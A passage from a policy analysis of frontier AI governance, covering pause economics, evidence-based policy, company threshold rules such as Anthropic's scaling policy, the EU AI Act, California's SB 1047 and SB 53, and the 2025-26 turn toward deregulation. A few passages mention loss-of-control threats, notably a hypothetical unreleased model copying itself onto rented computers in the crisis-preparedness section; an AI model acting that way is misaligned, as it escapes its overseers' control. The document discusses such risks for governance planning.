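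A developer that pauses alone also risks losing its lead to rivals. In one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the leading developer needs 35.5 months of safety research to bring the risk below a chosen ceiling, but has only 12 months before it loses its lead. In that model, the best choice is either to pause for the whole lead or not to pause at all. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also puts the longest lone pause at about 12 months, and the figure hardly changes if the period of rapid AI progress lasts three years instead of 18 months. Both 12-month figures follow largely from the assumption that a rival needs about a year to catch up. Bostrom puts the actual lead at "a small number of months", which would leave even less time.

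### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the pause letter in 2023 and set out a broader alternative two years later in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything because people and organisations adopt new methods much more slowly than laboratories invent them.

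They therefore put resilience ahead of restriction. Resilience means making society better at absorbing and repairing harm, wherever it comes from. A developer cannot easily tell whether a request for a persuasive email comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but better email filters and browser warnings stop fraud whether AI or a person wrote the email. In the worked example, launching at once would beat waiting if resilience could cut the loss from 2,000 to below 90.

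Narayanan and Kapoor also think restriction can make society more fragile. If governments allowed only a few licensed companies to offer powerful models, a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it, and those companies would gain a great deal of power. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They want governments to spend money on reducing the uncertainty, and the policy advice in Narayanan's slides on the essay is to "improve resilience, promote diffusion".

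Critics have challenged the forecast of slow change that supports much of this. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an online forum, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not that they must stay gradual. Its author still thinks some of the policy conclusions may be right, because a country facing an abnormal technology should not slow its own defences. A review on the legal site Jotwell adds that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that already exist, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

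Slow adoption protects people from harms that grow with use. It offers much less protection if a company loses control of a model inside its own laboratory, before any bank or hospital has bought it. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary safety engineering, such as monitoring and automatic cut-offs, can prevent such a loss of control. They disagree with the pause campaigners largely about whether that is true, and the comparison with electricity offers little help in answering that question.

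### How much evidence a rule should need

Many researchers and companies responded to talk of catastrophe by asking for "evidence-based" AI policy. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet image collection helped start the modern AI boom, argued in early 2025 that policy should be based on science, not science fiction. A rule based on speculation may target a danger that never comes, while developers pay for it from the first day. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which Li wrote with Rishi Bommasani and other academics, called for more research on AI risks and more openness from companies so that lawmakers would have better evidence.

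Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard guarantees delay and leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. Familiar harms are easier to measure than unprecedented ones, and companies control access to much of the evidence outsiders would need. Casper and his co-authors point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s also called for more evidence, and gained years without regulation.

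The law professor Noam Kolt gives other reasons to doubt that the evidence will appear by itself. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), he notes that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety, and that new abilities in AI models often surprise their developers. Conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss dangers they cannot quantify. He wants cost-benefit analysis to put more weight on the worst outcomes, and governments to try several kinds of regulation in case one fails.

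The comparison with tobacco is only partly convincing. By the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the tobacco companies were disputing it. Nobody has comparably strong evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. The tobacco history shows that an industry can abuse a demand for proof, but it doesn't follow that everyone who demands proof is stalling.

In practice, the two camps agree on much. Casper and his co-authors propose 15 goals for regulation, most of them ways to produce evidence, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and his colleagues also want companies to disclose more. Such rules make waiting more valuable, because governments learn more while they wait. The camps disagree mainly about restricting a model before anyone has documented harm from it. A company's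 position is harder to defend if it asks for evidence but opposes having to disclose it, since the regulator would then never have enough to act on.

### Could governments still restrain AI later?

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if governments can still act once they have it, and Barnett thinks they may lose that ability. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an eventual worldwide halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop frontier development on demand, and warn that development might not be safe to resume for decades. *The Closing Window* more modestly proposes that governments that do not want a halt today keep the ability to impose one.

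Barnett imagines an agreement that bans training above a set amount of computation. Countries would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect each other's. This is possible for now because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a handful of factories make nearly all of them. He identifies 15 developments that could make such an agreement harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. These are six of them:

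| Development | Effect on restraint | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to places nobody tracks | Developers can train models in secret | With difficulty |
| Algorithms keep improving | Small groups of chips become enough to train a dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | It can run on a few chips, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
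| Society comes to depend on AI | Limits cost more and meet more public opposition | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against limits | Yes |
| Countries refuse inspections | Rivals cannot trust each other to comply | Yes |

Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do once it is trained. Governments may therefore pass a point of no return without noticing. Barnett advises them to act early by tracking chips, requiring new ones to report their location, keeping chip production concentrated, making companies report what their models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China.

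He describes the costs of these steps as relatively small but does not estimate them. Chips that stop working unless they report their location would give governments considerable power over computing, and Bostrom worries that the systems for enforcing a pause could make the future more authoritarian. Still, the steps would certainly cost less than a halt, and some of them would also help a government that only wanted to enforce safety tests.

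Political support for restraint can grow as well as shrink. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that what seems politically feasible has been shifting, and quote a 2026 encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV calls for politics capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Barnett himself notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust. His case is stronger for technical changes, some of which he considers almost impossible to undo.

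His recommendations may not achieve enough on that side, however, because none of them slows research on algorithms. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 400 in five years. If it falls by a factor of 60 a year, the same model will take fewer than 30 chips in two years. Tracking large data centres would then keep the option open for a few years at most, unless governments also restricted research. Barnett expects such restrictions to be difficult to enforce and verify.

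His point about missing warning signs also weakens his own argument. An option is valuable because its owner can learn more before deciding whether to use it. If the point of no return comes without warning, a government that builds the monitoring system and then waits for proof will lose the option anyway. To benefit from the option, the government would have to be willing to stop AI development on incomplete evidence.

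## Threshold rules and the laws of 2024

A threshold rule, also called an if-then commitment, is a duty that begins only when a model reaches a stated level of capability, computing power or risk. The idea is that people who want to restrict AI before anyone has proved harm and people who want to wait for proof can sometimes agree in advance on what evidence would be enough. AI companies began writing such rules for themselves in 2023, and in 2024 lawmakers in the European Union and California tried to put some into law.

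### How a threshold rule works

Writing a threshold rule takes four steps. Anthropic's rule on weapons is a well-documented example.

1. Name a dangerous capability. Anthropic chose the ability to help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons.
2. Choose a test. Evaluators can question the model about biology, or compare how far novices get with and without its help.
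3. Set the level, preferably with a margin. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to detect a dangerous capability while its models were still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from it. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation.)
4. State in advance which safeguards follow, and what happens if they aren't ready. Anthropic's were filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. If it could not put them in place, it would stop.

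The rule took effect in May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to trigger these safeguards, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. The rule was designed to follow the evidence, but it led to a precautionary decision. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, although it had not proved that the model was dangerous.

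A threshold rule appeals to both sides because, apart from the testing, it imposes almost no burden until the danger appears. Suppose a pause would cause a loss of 10, as in the earlier break-even example. Someone who sees a 2% chance that any model will reach the threshold expects the rule to cause a loss of 0.2. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects a loss of 6, but also expects the pause to be needed.

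Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, hoped in 2023 that people with different estimates of the risk could all support "conditional pausing". *RSPs are pauses done right*, by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, presented company threshold policies as the concrete proposal that pause campaigners lacked. Paul Christiano, another early advocate, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that they made a pause more likely but could not replace regulation. But people who agree on a rule because they expect different things from it may stop agreeing when a model nears the threshold.

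### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a Preparedness Framework, under which it would stop developing any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to define the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below that threshold, and publish its framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold.

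The commitments therefore went further than the White House pledges of 2023, which included tests but not a halt. But they were still voluntary. Each company chose its own thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided whether its model had crossed a threshold.

### How companies changed their promises to pause

Anthropic's policy had always contained an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

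Other companies made similar changes. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include keeping its existing weapons safeguards, publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and setting non-binding public goals for safety. It moved the hardest requirements, such as security that could withstand most state-backed hackers, into its recommendations for the industry.

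Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in a separate announcement:

- A company that paused alone would fall behind, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as the policy puts it.
- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could not call the risk low, but those tests did not show that it was high. Longer studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.
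- Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. The company had hoped that its thresholds would persuade them to act.
- It could not meet some of the later requirements alone. RAND had described the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, works for Anthropic and is married to its president. He gave another reason for the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

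The judgments were getting harder. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so the timing doesn't prove that this model caused it, but it shows why outsiders may distrust a company that can change the threshold its own model is approaching.

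Critics felt that Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, Landymore described the pledge as supposedly the whole point of the company. One participant in the online discussion of Karnofsky's post said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had relied on it when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples, and that his own writing on the subject had always allowed for exceptions. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

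Williams and Freund were more sympathetic. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought an honest policy was better than a promise it would not keep. But they noted that Anthropic would still mostly be "grading its own homework". They also noted that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and then justified release would attract much less attention.

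The competition argument is reasonable up to a point, since a lone pause may only change who builds the dangerous model. It does less to justify dropping a threshold on the grounds that a company faces pressure to misjudge whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic could also have reduced that pressure by letting an outsider make the judgement. The company says it eventually wants third parties to do this across the industry, but its new policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances.

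The new policy still contains two conditional promises to delay. Anthropic will delay if it clearly leads in building a model that can automate the work of top research teams, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if all its close rivals can show strong safety measures that it cannot yet match. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also said the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

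OpenAI reached a threshold of its own in 2026. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was revising its framework in August, as its model Astra neared the critical level for cyberattacks. New monitoring would add about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level: with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. The result was stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI's 2023 rule judged models after safeguards, so it would not necessarily have blocked Astra either. But reaching the highest level of danger now led to a more expensive release, not to the end of the project. (OpenAI did pause some of its work that year, for other reasons as well.)

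Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it if the run uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Developers would have to argue for safety even when no test had found a particular danger.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted the AI Act in spring 2024, and it came into force on 1 August that year. Most of it regulates how people use AI, with stricter rules for uses that could do more harm.

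| What the Act covers | Examples | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring, reading emotions at work or school, collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet | Do not do it |
| High-risk uses | Software for hiring, credit, exams, border control and courts | Manage risks, check data, keep records and provide human oversight |
| All general-purpose models | Models that can do many different tasks | Document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data |
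| General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft |

Some of the bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live face recognition in public places to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack, and the Act allows emotion-reading software for medical or safety reasons. It does not cover military AI.

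The bans are only partly precautionary. Governments and companies had already collected face images without consent, and there was evidence that emotion-reading software was unreliable. The ban on social scoring, however, was mainly a response to a practice Europeans feared might arrive. The duties for high-risk systems are closer to a measured response, because biased hiring and welfare software had already harmed people, and the Act lets companies sell hiring and welfare systems that meet its requirements. The EU later delayed these duties.

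The rules for the largest models are the most precautionary part of the Act, because no model had caused the large-scale harm they are meant to prevent. A company that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model has to notify the European Commission, which presumes that the model carries systemic risk unless the company can show otherwise. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, change the threshold, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. The rules come close to a strong precautionary rule, but a company does not have to prove that its model is safe before selling it.

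The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on all developers of "foundation models", models that others build products on. Companies had lobbied against strict rules. Time magazine reported that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

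The strongest resistance came from member states. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and an adviser to it, had been France's digital minister. Both governments feared regulation would hold their companies back while American ones pulled further ahead.

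The December 2023 compromise gave Parliament binding duties backed by fines, but the demanding ones applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 was thought to exceed that threshold, while Mistral's models at the time were not. Developers of most openly released models were exempt from some of the paperwork, and companies could show compliance by following a code of practice that they would help to write. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of Parliament complained that an argument about European independence had also helped an American company.

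Setting the threshold at 10²⁵ made technical sense, since the largest models were also the most capable. It also helped politically by letting European governments support strict rules that would at first apply mainly to foreign companies. This helps to explain why governments that had opposed the rules in November could accept them in December.

### California's SB 1047

California had more influence over frontier models than most countries, because many of the leading developers were based there. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. In its final form the bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered modified versions of those models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations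 and cost more than $10 million. At the time, no released model was known to have passed 10²⁶ operations.

Developers of these models would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down the copies they controlled;
- test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent it;
- keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
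- hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers.

Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack on infrastructure or an AI acting with little human supervision. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules.

Much of SB 1047 resembled what the companies had just promised in Seoul, where they had agreed to publish safety frameworks and withhold models that were too dangerous. The bill would have made those promises enforceable in California. Several of the companies opposed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, whose head had asked the Senate for federal licensing a year earlier, argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety and that a state law could drive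 talent away.

The opponents' financial stakes differed. Fei-Fei Li feared that the bill would hurt academics and small developers who build on openly released models, since companies might stop sharing those models to avoid liability. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Other California Democrats in Congress asked for a veto.

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Elon Musk backed it although it would have applied to his own company. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill.

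Wiener amended the bill several times to answer objections. In August the legislature removed a proposed agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for lying to the state. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, though a court could still order a developer to stop. Anthropic had asked for many of these changes, and its head, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Most other corporate opponents kept their position, which suggests that they objected to more than the details.

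Both sides also claimed public support. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 59% of Californians in support in July and 20% against. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against. The Chamber's pollsters told people that the bill would create a new regulatory agency and could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. The $100 million threshold excluded nearly all small startups, and the legislature removed the agency from the bill. The institute's questions emphasised safety tests and the prevention of disasters, which few people would oppose in principle. The institute's result is more believable because its description was closer to the bill, but most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 before the polls.

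The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in late August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### Newsom's reasons and the text of the bill

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's approach.

Newsom's best argument was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A small model trained on biological data could have fallen well below both thresholds, and President Biden's order had set a much lower reporting threshold for such models. Wiener's first version also covered models that performed similarly to the largest ones, but he dropped that clause and added the cost threshold, partly to reassure smaller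 developers. Still, the argument supports a broader bill, and the veto left both large and small models without these rules.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model. The bill's text only partly supports these objections. A developer would have had to test a covered model however customers used it, but the tests and safeguards concerned only mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, and the bill set no separate standards for basic functions. The setting is also a poor guide to these dangers, because somebody could ask an ordinary chatbot for help with a weapon.

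He wrote that regulation had to adapt to keep up with a young technology. But the bill would have let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, and it would have required developers to review their safety plans every year. He could have correctly objected that the agency could not lower the $100 million cost threshold, so regulators could not have extended the law to cheap but dangerous models without new legislation.

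Finally, he complained that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Nobody had shown that danger begins at 10²⁶ operations, but the bill would have produced some of the missing evidence through tests, audits and incident reports.

Newsom's incentives may explain the veto better than these arguments do. His veto message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and two weeks earlier he had said publicly that the bill could have a "chilling effect" on the industry. If companies left, voters could blame him, whereas the disasters the bill was meant to prevent had no victims yet. He was willing to regulate AI in other ways, and signed 17 other bills that month on subjects such as deepfakes and AI-generated content. Those bills dealt mostly with harms that people could already see, and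 threatened the big developers less. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law based on disclosure.

### Do thresholds depend on predicting the danger?

A threshold rule works only if the people who write it identify the right danger and can measure it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises governments for trying to rank threats by likelihood and then preparing for the worst of them. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as the COVID-19 virus does.

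They think that if-then commitments partly avoid this problem, because a company can prepare for a capability without knowing when it will arrive. The company still has to guess which capability matters. Disputes about where the line is, or whether a model has crossed it, can also block action. Thresholds differ between developers, and outsiders have no reliable way to check them. Company rules also don't specify what a government should do once a model crosses a threshold.

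Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from the response instead. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can work out today who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power it would need to have the computers shut down, without estimating how likely such an event is. The same preparation could be useful in several other emergencies. In a small trial, the researchers rated 13 of 65 possible government abilities against a range of scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13, so having only half of them might be of little use. At most two researchers made each rating, and the team treats the results as an illustration. Their method doesn't provide a test for when a government should stop a developer, so it complements threshold rules but cannot replace them.

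Computing thresholds based only on the scale of training are also likely to miss some dangerous models. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that recent models have improved partly through further training after the main run and by computing for longer when they answer.

The usual reply is that lawmakers and companies can revise their thresholds. Xavier wants automatic triggers for stricter controls, with a review every three or six months. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group of mostly Chinese experts and companies, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for cases where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, then reassessing them regularly.

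Revising a rule can make it more accurate, but it can also make the rule easier to avoid. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at the point where AI could compress two years of earlier progress into one. In April it clarified that this meant progress in AI overall, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI was speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down by as much. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway improvement, which a constant pace would not indicate. That reasoning is defensible, but under this rule a model could double the pace of AI progress without triggering the extra duties if a shortage of chips halved it at the same time.

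It matters who revises the thresholds. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold, and a Californian agency could have changed the one in SB 1047. Neither sells AI models, so neither would lose revenue by finding that a model had exceeded the threshold, though both would need the companies' test results to know where to set it.

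## The turn from precaution to competition, 2025 to mid-2026

At the end of 2024 the European Union had a binding law on AI, and American developers had to report their largest training runs to the government. Over the next year and a half, Washington and Brussels withdrew or postponed much of this. The United States had a new president and China seemed to be catching up, but nobody had shown that AI was less dangerous than people had feared in 2023.

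### Washington and the Paris summit

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving this. He also told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel anything that conflicted with the new policy.

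The duty to report large training runs was easy to end because Congress had never made it law. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring regular reports but had not finalized it. Some of the safety work continued after the department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center kept testing models for dangers to national security.

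In February 2025 France hosted the third international AI summit, after those at Bletchley and in Seoul. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* points out that the organisers had replaced "safety" in the summit's title with "action", which in practice meant adopting AI. More than 60 governments, including China's, signed a declaration in favour of open, ethical and safe AI, but the United States and Britain refused (Semafor, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit*, 2025). Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

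The two governments gave different reasons. A British spokesman said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Taken at face value, that means the declaration did too little. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, thinks Britain also wanted to stay close to the United States and already preferred a less precautionary approach than the EU's (University of Oxford, *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*).

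Governments that signed were worried about competition too. A month earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a new reasoning model for free, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 17%. In Paris, President Macron and the head of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to cut red tape. DeepSeek's success was good evidence that China was close behind. It provided little evidence about how dangerous AI was, but it made any country that adopted restrictions on its own seem more likely to fall behind.

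### A moratorium on regulation

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws while developers carried on with their work. The 2023 letter, by contrast, had asked developers to stop while others wrote rules.

One defence of the idea, National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025), resembles an argument for precaution. It argues that nobody knows which uses of AI will matter most, or whether early rules will lock in today's technology. It adds that laws are hard to repeal once somebody benefits from them, and that many states lack the expertise to write good ones. It cites research in which a greater risk of lawsuits against plastics suppliers badly damaged innovation in medical implants. It therefore treats a bad law as the harm that might be irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on the regulator.

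That is a fair warning about hasty laws but a weak case for the bill in Congress. Ten years is a long wait in a field where models go out of date within months. The writers also wanted a single federal approach to replace the state laws, but the bill did not contain one.

Duffy reports in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws on sexual and political deepfakes, among others. A Senate committee under Ted Cruz attached it to $500 million in broadband grants. It was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's tax bill.

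The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz had agreed on a shorter, milder version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. She then backed out, and Cruz himself urged the Senate to drop the measure, according to *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). Still, a wide coalition opposed it, including unions, consumer and civil rights groups, religious organisations, state legislators and attorneys general. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their own states had good AI laws, and some worried about losing the broadband money.

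Blackburn said that until Congress passed its own protections, the moratorium could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Tennessee has a large music industry, and in 2024 it passed a law against AI imitations of performers' voices. As Mancur Olson's theory would suggest, the AI companies lost when they faced other organised groups. Nearly 100 state laws stayed in force, by the count in Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

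### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing. A Commission official said "simplification is not deregulation". Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described the proposal as an attempt to boost competitiveness and head off criticism from large technology companies.

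The delay was also practical, because companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards that weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that parliamentary researchers keep up to date. Enforcing the rules before the standards existed would have been hard on companies. The Commission had wanted to tie the new dates partly to the standards being ready, but the member states and Parliament preferred fixed dates.

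Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the change |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems sold on their own, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
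| Ban on tools that make sexual images of real people without consent | Not in the Act | December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |

The EU therefore postponed its rules on harms that were already happening, such as biased hiring, but kept to its schedule for the rules on the largest models, which address feared disasters that had not happened. It also gave more power to the office that supervises those models. One likely reason is that the postponed high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, while the stricter duties for models fall on a few developers, most of them American.

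Critics attacked the change from both sides. The Regulatory Review describes how groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now feared that American pressure would undo protections they had worked for. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of companies and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they mostly gave Brussels more time. White & Case's advice to clients, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, supports her on this point, since businesses have longer to prepare but must still do almost as much.

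### The order against state laws

After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so without it. On 11 December 2025 he signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which accused Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He told the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

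The aim was preemption, meaning that national rules override state ones. A president cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, it would preserve state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The child safety exception addressed one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium in July.

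Trump's stated reason was that America had to win the race in AI. But three days earlier he had announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chips, which were much more powerful than the chips the company had previously been allowed to sell there. A government concerned only with staying ahead of China would probably not have done that. The two decisions are more consistent with an aim of helping American technology companies.

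California had the most to lose, because it had passed more AI laws since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Despite the threat, state legislators had introduced more AI bills by June 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a Future of Privacy Forum count reported in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). Most bills never become law, so the count is better evidence of legislators' interest than of new restrictions.

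### What California and New York passed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report how they assessed each new frontier model for catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law does not let the state keep a dangerous model off the market, and it does not require outside audits.

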